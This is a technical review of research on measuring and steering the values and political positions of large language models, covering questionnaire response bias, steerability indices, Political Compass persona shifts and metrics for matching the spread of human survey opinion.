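A human-like map does not show that a model has values in the way a person does, or even that its questionnaire scores mean the same thing as a person's. Psychologists check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to items meant to measure the same trait correlate. People's answers usually do, but a model's answers can correlate for a more mundane reason than a shared trait.

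Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires pair statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". If a respondent answers 4 out of 5 to both, the answers cancel out as evidence of anxiety and leave a preference for high numbers. With $F$ and $R$ as the average answers to the normal and reversed statements, and $m$ as the midpoint of the scale, the estimates are

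$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m.$$

Here the trait is 3, the midpoint, and the bias is +1. On the personality inventory, this bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The commercial models, including GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

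The PVQ has no reversed portraits, so it can't reveal a model's tendency to agree with every item. But subtracting each respondent's average removes any bias that raises all the answers equally, as long as the answers don't cluster at the top of the scale. On a moral foundations questionnaire scored with raw averages, a model that agrees with everything would appear to care about every foundation equally. In American samples, conservatives typically rate the foundations about equally, while liberals rate care and fairness well above the rest, so an auditor could mistake the model's tendency to agree for a conservative outlook.

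Meyer and colleagues tested models without a persona and did not test values, so their result doesn't contradict the value-anchor experiment. Rozen and colleagues also found that the basic prompt produced either almost no variation or inconsistent answers. The differences an anchor creates in the measured value may be large enough to outweigh the bias. Questionnaires are therefore more defensible for comparing personas within one model than for ranking the default values of different models.

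However, persona prompts can change more than the value they name. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. This component partly reflected how readily a model claimed feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. The models disagreed less on some items when told to answer as a typical human, and a score weighted toward those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. "Answer as a person who values equality" may therefore change a score partly through the words "as a person". A placebo prompt that names a person but no value would separate the effect of those words from the effect of the value.

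Comparing a model's score with a human average requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. The same items must go together, a given difference in the value must change the answers by the same amount, and respondents who hold the value equally strongly must give the same answers on average. Even human groups often fail the last condition. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of the 21-item PVQ in which comparisons of national averages were doubtful for this reason. The revised version does better on the first two conditions. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recovered all 19 of its values from 9,590 Chinese respondents.

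Researchers disagree about how strict the test of comparability across countries should be. *GYROval* (2026) describes the dispute over Welzel's index of emancipative values, which is related to the self-expression axis. Sokolov found that only the index's pro-choice component was comparable across countries, while Welzel considers the test too strict. The dispute matters less for measuring how steering changes a model's answers to the same questionnaire than for claiming that the steered model matches Sweden.

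The PVQ is freely available in dozens of languages, and a model may have learned during training, from papers about it, how a universalist is supposed to answer. That knowledge partly helps the model portray a universalist, but it can also make the model look better on a famous questionnaire than on an unfamiliar question about the same value. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias on personality items than on risk items, and suggest that models may have seen more personality questionnaires in training. New items that measure the same values would be a fairer test.

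Some researchers build scales from models' own answers instead. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five factors this way. One factor, social responsibility, correlated at 0.65 with Schwartz's benevolence, but another, rationality, had no strong counterpart among his values. Such a scale may better describe how models differ, but it has no human scores to check a portrayal against.

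### Targets in plain language

A fixed inventory can only express what its designers included. For example, someone might believe that adults should look after themselves, that children deserve every protection, and that the state does both jobs badly. No set of ten scores can express this view, although it fits in one sentence.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a model write such descriptions from people's earlier ratings of opinions, moral situations, offensive comments and other material. A second model read the profile and predicted how the same person would rate something new. The researchers measured the usefulness of a profile $V$ by how much it reduced the average prediction error (the log loss, $H$):

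$$I(V) = H(\text{no information}) - H(V).$$

In a hypothetical example, the error is 0.90 with no information, 0.70 with all of a person's earlier ratings, and 0.75 with the profile. The earlier ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75 percent of that reduction. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70 percent. They predicted ratings better than demographic details did on every dataset that included such details except OpinionQA, where party affiliation was already a strong predictor.

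This measures how informative a profile is, but not where it lies. There is no number for the distance between two profiles, and no way to ask for twice as much of one. *VALUEFLOW* comes closer to providing a unit by having models rank a text against others that express the same value, then converting the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. But it fits the scale separately for each value, so a 5 on universalism isn't the same amount as a 5 on power.

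How much detail a target needs depends on the questions. Sorensen and colleagues sorted OpinionQA respondents into groups, each with a shared profile. Two shared profiles preserved 51 percent of the usable information, and eight preserved about as much as a separate profile for each person. Opinions on those questions seem to follow a few common patterns, which a political scale might capture. Eight shared profiles lost much more information on moral situations and hate speech, where a short list of coordinates would probably miss much of what makes people disagree.

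## How far can a model be moved along a value or political scale?

The *reach* of a steering method is the distance between the lowest and highest positions on a scale that it can make a model express. A wide reach doesn't necessarily make a model easy to control, since the model might move to either end of the scale when prompted but not to points in between. Most studies measure how far models move, but few check whether they end up at the position the prompt specified.

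### Distance moved and room to move

Miehling and colleagues built their measure from statements that people with or without a given trait might make. They took the statements from a collection published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and kept 32 traits, including agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. Each trait has 300 statements per side, of which the researchers used 100 to steer the models and 200 to test them, so no test statement appeared in a model's instructions.

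The test question is "Is the following statement something you would say?", and the model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" it gives the higher probability. A model scores as more agreeable when it accepts "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" or rejects "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others". Because the test includes both kinds of statement, a model that always answers "yes" scores near the middle.

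The researchers turn these answers into a *beta distribution*, a curve over the positions from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each answer adds $2(c - 0.5)$ to $\alpha$ if it fits the trait or to $\beta$ if it goes against it, where $c$ is the confidence that the statement has the right label. An answer to a statement with a confidence of 0.95 therefore adds 0.9, and one with a confidence of 0.5 adds nothing. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so it is 0.7 if $\alpha$ reaches 35 and $\beta$ reaches 15. The curve narrows as answers accumulate. The curve for the unsteered model is its *base profile*, $p$.

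To steer the model, the researchers put $k$ statements from one side of the trait into the system prompt as principles and run the test again, which gives a steered profile, $p_k^+$ or $p_k^-$. They also work out the two extreme profiles, $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$, that would result if every answer went the same way. The upward index is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)},$$

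where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. This is the distance to the top before steering, minus the distance to the top after steering, divided by the distance between the two extremes. The downward index uses the distances to the bottom instead.

As a simplified example, suppose each profile is a single point, the extremes are exactly 0 and 1, and a model starts at 0.7. Principles that favour the trait move it to 0.9, so the upward index is $(0.3 - 0.1)/1 = 0.2$. Principles that oppose the trait move it to 0.4, so the downward index is $(0.7 - 0.4)/1 = 0.3$. If the favourable principles had instead moved the model down to 0.6, the upward index would be −0.1.

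The model's base position is 0.7, so its upward index could not exceed 0.3, while its downward index could reach 0.7. The downward index was larger, but the downward prompt closed only 43 percent of the distance available to it, compared with 67 percent for the upward prompt. A low index can therefore mean that the model had little room to move, not that it was hard to steer, and readers need the base position to distinguish the two.

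Miehling and colleagues report that models are generally more steerable in the negative direction. Their tables of default positions suggest that room explains a good part of this for at least one model. The table below sets the room that two models had, on average over the 32 traits, against how far a single principle moved them:

| | Average default | Room up | Upward index | Room down | Downward index |
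|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Granite-7B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The comparison is rough because the average indices cover only some of the traits. Still, a single sentence seems to have moved Llama most of the available distance in either direction. Granite could have moved far in both directions but moved little, so its low scores are better evidence of resistance to steering.

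A model can score so high on a trait by default that prompts can barely raise the score. Llama-3-8B scored 0.99 on political liberalism by default, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than 0.01. This is a limit of the questions and not necessarily of the model. Llama's default agreeableness score was also near the maximum, at 0.98. But when the researchers let Llama answer in its own words, GPT-4o ranked the reply Llama wrote under three agreeable principles as more agreeable than those it wrote under one or two. This is only one example, but it suggests that statements only an exceptionally agreeable person would accept could have revealed more movement.

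### Adding more principles

Plotting the index against $k$ shows how much each additional principle helps. For the belief that the ends justify the means, more principles generally moved the six models further. The more capable models reached higher index values and levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues think these models probably infer what the prompt is meant to elicit from the first few statements, which makes the rest redundant.

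For some models, most noticeably Phi-3-medium, the curve also falls in places. One possible reason is that a long list of principles resembles a many-shot jailbreak, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour. A defence against this attack may also make a model less responsive to the list.

If a model's curve levels off at once, its score from a single principle is close to the furthest this kind of prompt can move it, but if the curve is still climbing, that score understates how far such prompts can move the model.

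But $k$ measures only how strongly the prompt steers the model. Every principle points toward one end of the trait, so no number of principles amounts to a request to be slightly more conscientious. If three principles move a model to 0.8, we can't judge that score right or wrong, because the prompt didn't specify a target.

### Asking for a particular strength

*VALUEFLOW* tested ten models by asking them to express each of 32 values at four levels: strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects and strongly rejects. The values came from Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory and lists of rights and duties. The 500 prompts came in equal numbers from five datasets, including OpinionQA and two collections of moral situations. Some requests described the strength in words, while others gave the model three sample texts that expressed the value at about the requested strength. The researchers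 scored each reply on their ranking-based scale from −10 to 10 and calculated the gain over the unsteered reply.

The ten models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved the least, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Their average scores on benevolence and universalism stayed close to the default even when they were asked to reject those values strongly. Scores for Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.1 rose clearly when the prompt asked for more of a value and fell moderately when it asked for less. Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-32B moved the furthest in both directions, and their scores on benevolence and universalism dropped substantially. Sample texts produced the same ordering of models as verbal descriptions, but less extreme scores. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so their successors may rank differently.

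The researchers also tried steering through activations, but this gave them only limited control. Miehling and colleagues expected activation steering to be generally more effective than prompting.

Conformity and several of the moral foundations stayed near their defaults in every model, whether the prompt called for more or less of them. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt called for more but fell little when it called for less. Many of Schwartz's values and many duties moved in both directions. Security started so high that it had little room to rise, so most of its movement was downward. The same ceiling effect limits Miehling and colleagues' index.

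*VALUEFLOW* defines a model as steerable if its reply expresses a value at approximately the strength requested. The gains instead measure how far a model's score moves from its default. The sample texts for "slightly values" had scores between 3 and 7. Suppose a prompt built from these texts leaves one model at its default score of 6 and moves another from 6 to 9. The first model did what the prompt asked but has a gain of zero, while the second overshot and would look more steerable because its gain is 3. The "strongly steerable" group therefore contains the models whose scores move a long way, and these may not be the models that match the requested strength.

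The researchers treat the four levels as relative to each value's range, so they don't require the models to match fixed numbers. A weaker requirement would be that the four requests produce replies in the right order. The researchers do report a graded response, but it differs between the positive and negative sides.

### Several values at once

A person's outlook involves more than one value, so the researchers also asked for several values at once, starting with pairs. When the two values were similar, the effects roughly added up. Asking for one strongly and the other slightly moved the model more along the first value, and reversing the strengths moved it more along the second.

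Opposed values interfered with each other. When a prompt told models to strongly reject two opposed values, one often fell sharply while the other fell only a little or rose. This happened with conformity and hedonism, which are opposite each other on Schwartz's circle. People who reject both are unusual, so the request goes against the pattern that models reproduce when a prompt names only one value. But a model that follows this pattern will inaccurately portray a particular person who does reject both.

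With five values, each prompt asked the model to express one strongly and two slightly, and to reject one slightly and one strongly. The researchers varied which value got which strength. The strongly requested value dominated the result. Requests to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. For example, when a prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, benevolence tended to end up near neutral. When a prompt asked for strong universalism and slightly more conformity, conformity could still fall.

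Breaking a single value into its parts worked better. Asking for caring and dependability moved models about as far on benevolence as asking for benevolence directly, and occasionally further. This could help with values that models tend not to express when asked for them by name, but the two methods differed most on values that it was already hard to make models reject.

### Moving across a political map

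On the Political Compass, the economic axis runs from left (−10) to right (+10) and the social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10). The axes form four quadrants, so researchers can ask which quadrants a model can be moved into.

Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters take the test as each of 200,000 characters. The characters came from PersonaHub, a collection of short descriptions written by language models. Most of the characters landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and measured the average shift.

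The right-authoritarian label moved all four models in the intended direction on both axes. Llama-3.1-8B moved the most, by 2.19 points on the economic axis and 3.20 on the social one. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral and Zephyr about 2 points to the left and between 1 and 2 points in the libertarian direction. It barely moved Llama and Qwen on the economic axis, and on the social axis it moved them slightly in the authoritarian direction, by 0.68 and 0.47 points.

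The group repeated the experiment with cleaned-up descriptions and three larger models. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, report these average shifts, among others:

| | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
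| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The label "left-libertarian" moved Qwen2.5-7B almost three points to the right, further than "right-authoritarian" did. Under the "left-libertarian" label, all four small models moved in the opposite economic direction from 2024. Mistral moved 0.68 points right, whereas in 2024 it had moved 2.18 points left. The questionnaire and the label were the same, so some other detail of the set-up must have a large effect, and neither set of results reliably shows how these small models respond on the economic axis. The three large models all moved in the intended direction on both axes.

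The models also moved much further toward the right-authoritarian corner than toward the left-libertarian one. On the social axis, Llama-3.1-70B shifted 7.18 points when steered toward the former and 1.90 when steered toward the latter. An informal check with GPT-5.1 on 100 characters showed the same imbalance. As with Miehling and colleagues' index, these distances don't show which label the models followed more readily, because the models started mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant and had less room to move in that direction.

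The later study also measured how much of the map the characters covered without any label, as the share of grid cells in which at least one character landed. Coverage ranged from 14 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 49 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Every model put some characters in every quadrant, although Qwen2.5-7B reached only 4 percent of the authoritarian-left one. Because one character in 200,000 attempts is enough to cover a cell, coverage shows which positions a model can produce at all, but it is weak evidence of whether a user could get a particular position by asking for it.

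In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked for positions more directly. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with a persona for each of the four quadrants, with a centrist persona, and with no persona. Each condition had 300 combinations of language, wording and answer layout, so the averages depend less on any one prompt. The researchers also submitted 372 random sets of answers to the Compass website and used the results to estimate its unpublished scoring weights. These estimates predicted scores that weren't used to derive them to within a few thousandths of a point.

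Without a persona, Gemma 3 12B had an economic position of −2.73 on a 20-point scale. It moved to +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and to −7.42 as a Marxist, a range of 14.36 points. It moved about twice as far to the right as to the left, but the difference is much smaller as a share of the distance available in each direction, at 76 percent to the right and 65 percent to the left. In general, the larger models in both families separated the personas more clearly. Longer persona descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the economic extremes but made no difference to the smallest ones.

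To see what lay behind the positions, the researchers counted how many of a model's answers pointed toward the assigned quadrant. A model that ignored the content of the questions would score 0.50. The two largest models scored as follows:

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen3-32B: economic | Qwen3-32B: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
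| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

When asked to answer as the authoritarian left, both models gave mostly left-wing answers to economic questions, but on social questions Gemma's answers were only slightly more authoritarian than chance and Qwen's were slightly less. Excluding the smallest Gemma model, which scored about 0.50 on everything, this persona averaged 0.74 on the economic axis and 0.48 on the social one. Refusals don't account for the social result, since a search found them in only 0.04 percent of the models' explanations of their answers to social questions.

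Some of these misses may be due to how the Compass scores answers. When playing the authoritarian left, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The Compass scores that answer as libertarian, though plenty of authoritarian socialists would have given it. A model can therefore appear to miss the target even when it portrays the ideology faithfully. The researchers give only a few such examples, so we don't know how much of the gap such answers account for.

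### Reach and accuracy

Suppose a researcher asks two models for five positions on an economic axis. The numbers here are invented:

| Requested position | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | Reach | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −8 | −8 | −3 | +8 | +8 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Model B | −5 | −3 | −1 | +2 | +4 | 9 | 2.2 |

Model A reaches both extremes exactly but misses every position in between. It gives an extreme position when asked for a moderate one, and its default position when asked for the centre. Model B always moves less than requested, but its positions are in the same order as the requested ones. A study that tested only the two extremes would rank A far above B, even though their average errors are the same.

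A user who wants −4 from Model B can probably get it by asking for about −6, because its errors are regular. This kind of adjustment would not help with Model A, which seems to have no positions between its default and the far right. Model B, however, cannot be made to portray a committed socialist or libertarian. Reporting reach together with the error at each position would show both problems, while averaging the errors hides them.

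None of the political studies above tested a series of positions like this. The closest test is the centrist persona of Debevc and colleagues, and the results look more like Model A than Model B. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61 percent of the economic questions and 57 percent of the social ones. With the centrist persona, those shares fell to 21 and 26 percent. But its answers mostly stayed on the same side. The share that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 percent on the economic questions, and the share that leaned libertarian rose from 70 to 71 percent on the social ones. None of the other models changed sides much either.

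Softer answers move the model's position toward the centre of the map, so the centrist persona can seem to have worked even though the model still takes the left-libertarian side about as often as before. Whether it should have changed sides depends on what counts as a centrist. The researchers point out that the centre of the Compass needn't match the average opinion of any public. A centrist in a country where most people support public healthcare might well give a moderately left-wing answer about it. Measuring how accurately the model portrays centrists would require answers from self-described centrists, which this study didn't collect.

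Other kinds of answers can produce a central position too. Gemma 3 1B stayed near the centre under every persona because its answers had almost nothing to do with the questions. Under the authoritarian-left persona, Gemma 3 27B gave strong answers to 87 percent of the social questions, but these were split about evenly between the two sides of the scale and so tended to cancel out.

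## How closely does a steered model match the spread of opinion in a group?

A model can match a group's average position, or its most common answer, and still leave out much of the disagreement within the group. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call the task of matching the whole spread *distributional alignment*. For each question, they steer a model toward a group, obtain an opinion distribution $Q$ from it, and compare this with the group's own distribution $P$. Their score is the total variation distance,

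$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|,$$

averaged over all questions and groups. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. When Pew asked Americans how important it is to believe in God in order to be good and moral, 54.8 percent called it important and 45.2 percent didn't, so a model that always answers "important" is off by 0.452.

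### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance instead, and the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over the four answers to Pew's question about legal access and gun violence, and two models try to match it:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein (steps) |
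|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.6 |

Model B has the lower total variation distance because it misplaces fewer answers. But it moves a fifth of the group from one end of the scale to the other, while every answer that Model A misplaces is only one step off. Model A therefore has the lower Wasserstein distance, which is the more sensible measure for a question like this.

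A measure that counts the steps between answers only works when the answers have an order. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys, includes one on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. The last two answers have no obvious number of steps between them, so total variation is safer. Some researchers use a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that any respondent chose.

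### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Meister and colleagues tested three ways for a model to express a distribution. The first, the log-probability distribution, uses the model's next-token probabilities for the answer letters. In the second, the model writes a sequence of 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group were answering in turn, and the researchers count how often each letter appears. In the third, the verbalized distribution, the model writes a percentage for each answer.

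They first tried all three methods on a task with a known solution. They gave GPT-4 a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the model should give the token for heads a probability of 0.6. GPT-4's next-token probabilities were far from the stated ones, but the results were much closer when it wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

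So a poor match between log-probabilities and a group's opinions doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the group. The survey results had the same pattern. These are average distances over three datasets and two steering methods:

| | Percentages | 30 letters | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
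| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share, scored 0.363. GPT-4 did much better than this when it wrote percentages and much worse when the researchers read its log-probabilities. The models are now old, but the result still matters for interpreting the many earlier studies that used only log-probabilities.

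Log-probabilities did badly partly because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. *Temperature scaling* spreads the probability more evenly without changing how the answers rank. It cut GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. The researchers chose the amount of spreading using the human answers, so these figures are also optimistic.

All five models in the study did worse with 30-letter sequences than with percentages, by 9 percent (GPT-3.5) to 44 percent (Opus). Meister and colleagues call this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Some of the gap is sampling error, because even 30 answers drawn at random from the group's true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. A longer sequence would make the comparison fairer.

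### Political opinions and taste in books

The three datasets were 100 of OpinionQA's contentious questions, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly, and a new set of book ratings. The researchers collected the ratings because they wanted opinions that differ between groups but don't directly express political or cultural values. Based on summaries, 346 people each used a four-point scale to rate how likely they were to read 26 books. The set contained 235 books, which *The New York Times* had picked as the best of the past two decades.

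They steered the models with a persona prompt, or with the same prompt plus the group's real answer distributions for five similar questions. This second method is *few-shot steering*. The results for written percentages were:

| | OpinionQA: GPT-4 | OpinionQA: Opus | Books: GPT-4 | Books: Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.400 | 0.452 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| Persona | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.285 |
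| Persona and five examples | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

On political questions, the persona prompt cut the distance roughly in half. But the six target groups were Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people, and several are probably close to the national average on many questions. Measuring how much of the improvement came from naming the right group would require a placebo prompt, such as one about Americans as a whole, because the unsteered prompt didn't mention any group.

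On books, both models did worse with the persona prompt than with no steering, and no persona-steered model beat the uniform guess, however it expressed the distribution. The models seem to have relied on a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. On average, the five models estimated that 13 percent of Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book and 25 percent were "very likely" to. The real figures were 33 and 12 percent. Showing the models five examples of the group's answers greatly reduced this error.

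Hundreds of crowd workers did the same task for the political questions and the books. Their estimates were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Opus. Workers who estimated their own group's views were not significantly more accurate than those who estimated another group's. Meister and colleagues don't consider beating these workers much of an achievement, because people are known to misjudge what the other party thinks, and nobody would accept a survey in which respondents guessed other people's answers.

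### Written percentages and actual answers

Even if written percentages match people best, a model that writes good percentages may still behave quite differently when it answers as a member of the group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls the written percentages the model's "knowledge distribution" and the log-probabilities its "behavior distribution", because the log-probabilities determine which answer the model gives.

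Researchers put World Values Survey questions to three open models steered toward 66 countries and regions. On average, for 37 percent of the questions, the most likely answer in the distribution a model wrote out for a group differed from the most likely answer when it was told to answer as a typical member. In a hypothetical example, a model might write that 45 percent of Mexicans would call something "very important" and 35 percent "rather important", but choose "rather important" when told to answer as a typical Mexican.

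The percentages scored higher on alignment, at 0.843 to 0.875 against 0.765 to 0.804. Both methods were about equally good at identifying each country's most common answer, so the percentages scored higher mainly because they matched the spread better. The researchers compared spreads using *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split. A split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent has an entropy of about 0.12. In a later experiment with six models and the same three datasets as Meister and colleagues, average entropy was 0.75 for human answers, 0.85 for written percentages and 0.32 for log-probabilities. The models' answers therefore varied too little when measured by log-probabilities, while their written percentages were somewhat too even. The six models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the problem was not limited to the models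 of 2024.

The 37 percent is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, one prompt called for a single answer from a typical respondent, and the other called for a distribution. Always giving the most common answer is arguably correct for the first task, so a narrow distribution there is not necessarily an error. Second, the most likely answer may lead by only a point or two, so a disagreement about it can be trivial. Neither reason explains all the disagreements, because a model with a clear and consistent estimate of the most common answer should give it in both formats.

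### How Mongolia came second

Without any steering, the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B wrote matched survey answers from Mongolia better than those from any other country or region except the United States, although Liu and colleagues note that the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread fairly evenly, so a model that also spreads its percentages evenly will match them well without any information about Mongolia.

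Comparing the alignment scores with those of a uniform guess shows how much this matters. The last column applies the share of the distance closed, but starts from the uniform guess instead of the default:

| | OLMo's alignment | Uniform guess | Share of remaining distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

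OLMo's raw scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost the same, but the model closed far more of its initial distance from opinion in the United States. Mongolia ranked second for OLMo and between 8th and 26th for the other five models. Still, any score that doesn't correct for the initial distance favours groups whose opinions are evenly split. A persona prompt that makes a model spread its answers more widely can also favour these groups.

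### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise. They mix the log-probability distribution $D_{lp}$ with the verbalized distribution $D_{vb}$ using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$D = w\,D_{lp} + (1-w)\,D_{vb}.$$

They choose $w$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D_{vb}) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \max_{k \neq t} D_k - D_t\right),$$

where $t$ is the model's most likely answer according to its log-probabilities. The first term keeps the mixture close to the written percentages. The second is a penalty that applies whenever another answer overtakes $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is.

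For example, suppose the log-probabilities give 90, 5, 5 and 0 percent, and the model writes 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent. With $w = 0.3$, the mixture is 48, 29.5, 15.5 and 7 percent. The first answer leads, as it does in the log-probabilities, but the others keep substantial shares. If the group splits 35, 35, 20 and 10 percent, the mixture is off by 0.13 and the written percentages by 0.05.

The real results showed a similar trade-off. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture's most likely answer agreed with the model's behaviour 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the written percentages. But the mixture was also further from human opinion, with a total variation distance of 33.8 percent compared with 28.8 percent. The researchers count this as an improvement because they subtract the distance from the rate of agreement and give both equal weight. Someone who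 only wants to predict a poll would do better with the written percentages. The mixture's advantage also shrinks when the Wasserstein distance replaces total variation. Under persona prompts, the mixture then had the best score in 13 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and log-probabilities scored slightly better in the other five.

The mixture moved Mongolia down by 11 places on average, and from 2nd to 10th for OLMo. As a check, Liu and colleagues compared the alignment scores with the models' results on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the scores from the mixture agreed with the test results better than the scores from the written percentages did, but the test covered only 11 of the countries.

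Which distribution counts as steered behaviour depends on how someone will use the model. In a simulated society, each agent gives one answer at a time, so the relevant distribution is the spread of their answers over repeated runs. A researcher who only wants to forecast a poll can ask the model for percentages, and those percentages are then the relevant distribution. Meister and colleagues suggest another option, in which the model writes percentages and a random number generator draws the simulated answers from them. The complete system then has the spread of the written percentages, even though the model alone does not. The mixture describes a system only if that system draws its answers from the mixture. A high score for written percentages is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot told to talk like a Republican will give the range of answers that Republicans give.

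### Loss of variety

Reviewing earlier work, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) lists the misrepresentation of variation within populations and subgroups among the main objections to synthetic respondents. The largest test of this is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgements from people in more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 cases about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. Their score is

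$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $U$ is the uniform guess, so a model scores 0 if it does no better than this guess and 100 if it matches people perfectly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but reasoning at length before answering made little difference. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

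Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more divided, and base models did better on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a base model learns to give some probability to everything people write, while training on human feedback rewards concentrating on the single best response. They estimate that the narrower spread of answers lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46.

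The Mongolian problem may also explain part of this pattern. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, Hu and colleagues replace the denominator for each question with the average over its dataset. Suppose a dataset has one question on which opinion is divided and one on which it isn't, and a uniform guess is off by 0.05 on the first and 0.55 on the second. The average is 0.30, so the uniform guess scores +83 on the first question and −83 on the second. A model whose answers stay near uniform will therefore score very well on divided questions. The base models' answers were closer to uniform, since even the best of these models scored only 15.9 overall. The researchers also read the base models' log-probabilities but had the tuned models write percentages, so the two groups differed in how they were measured as well as in training.

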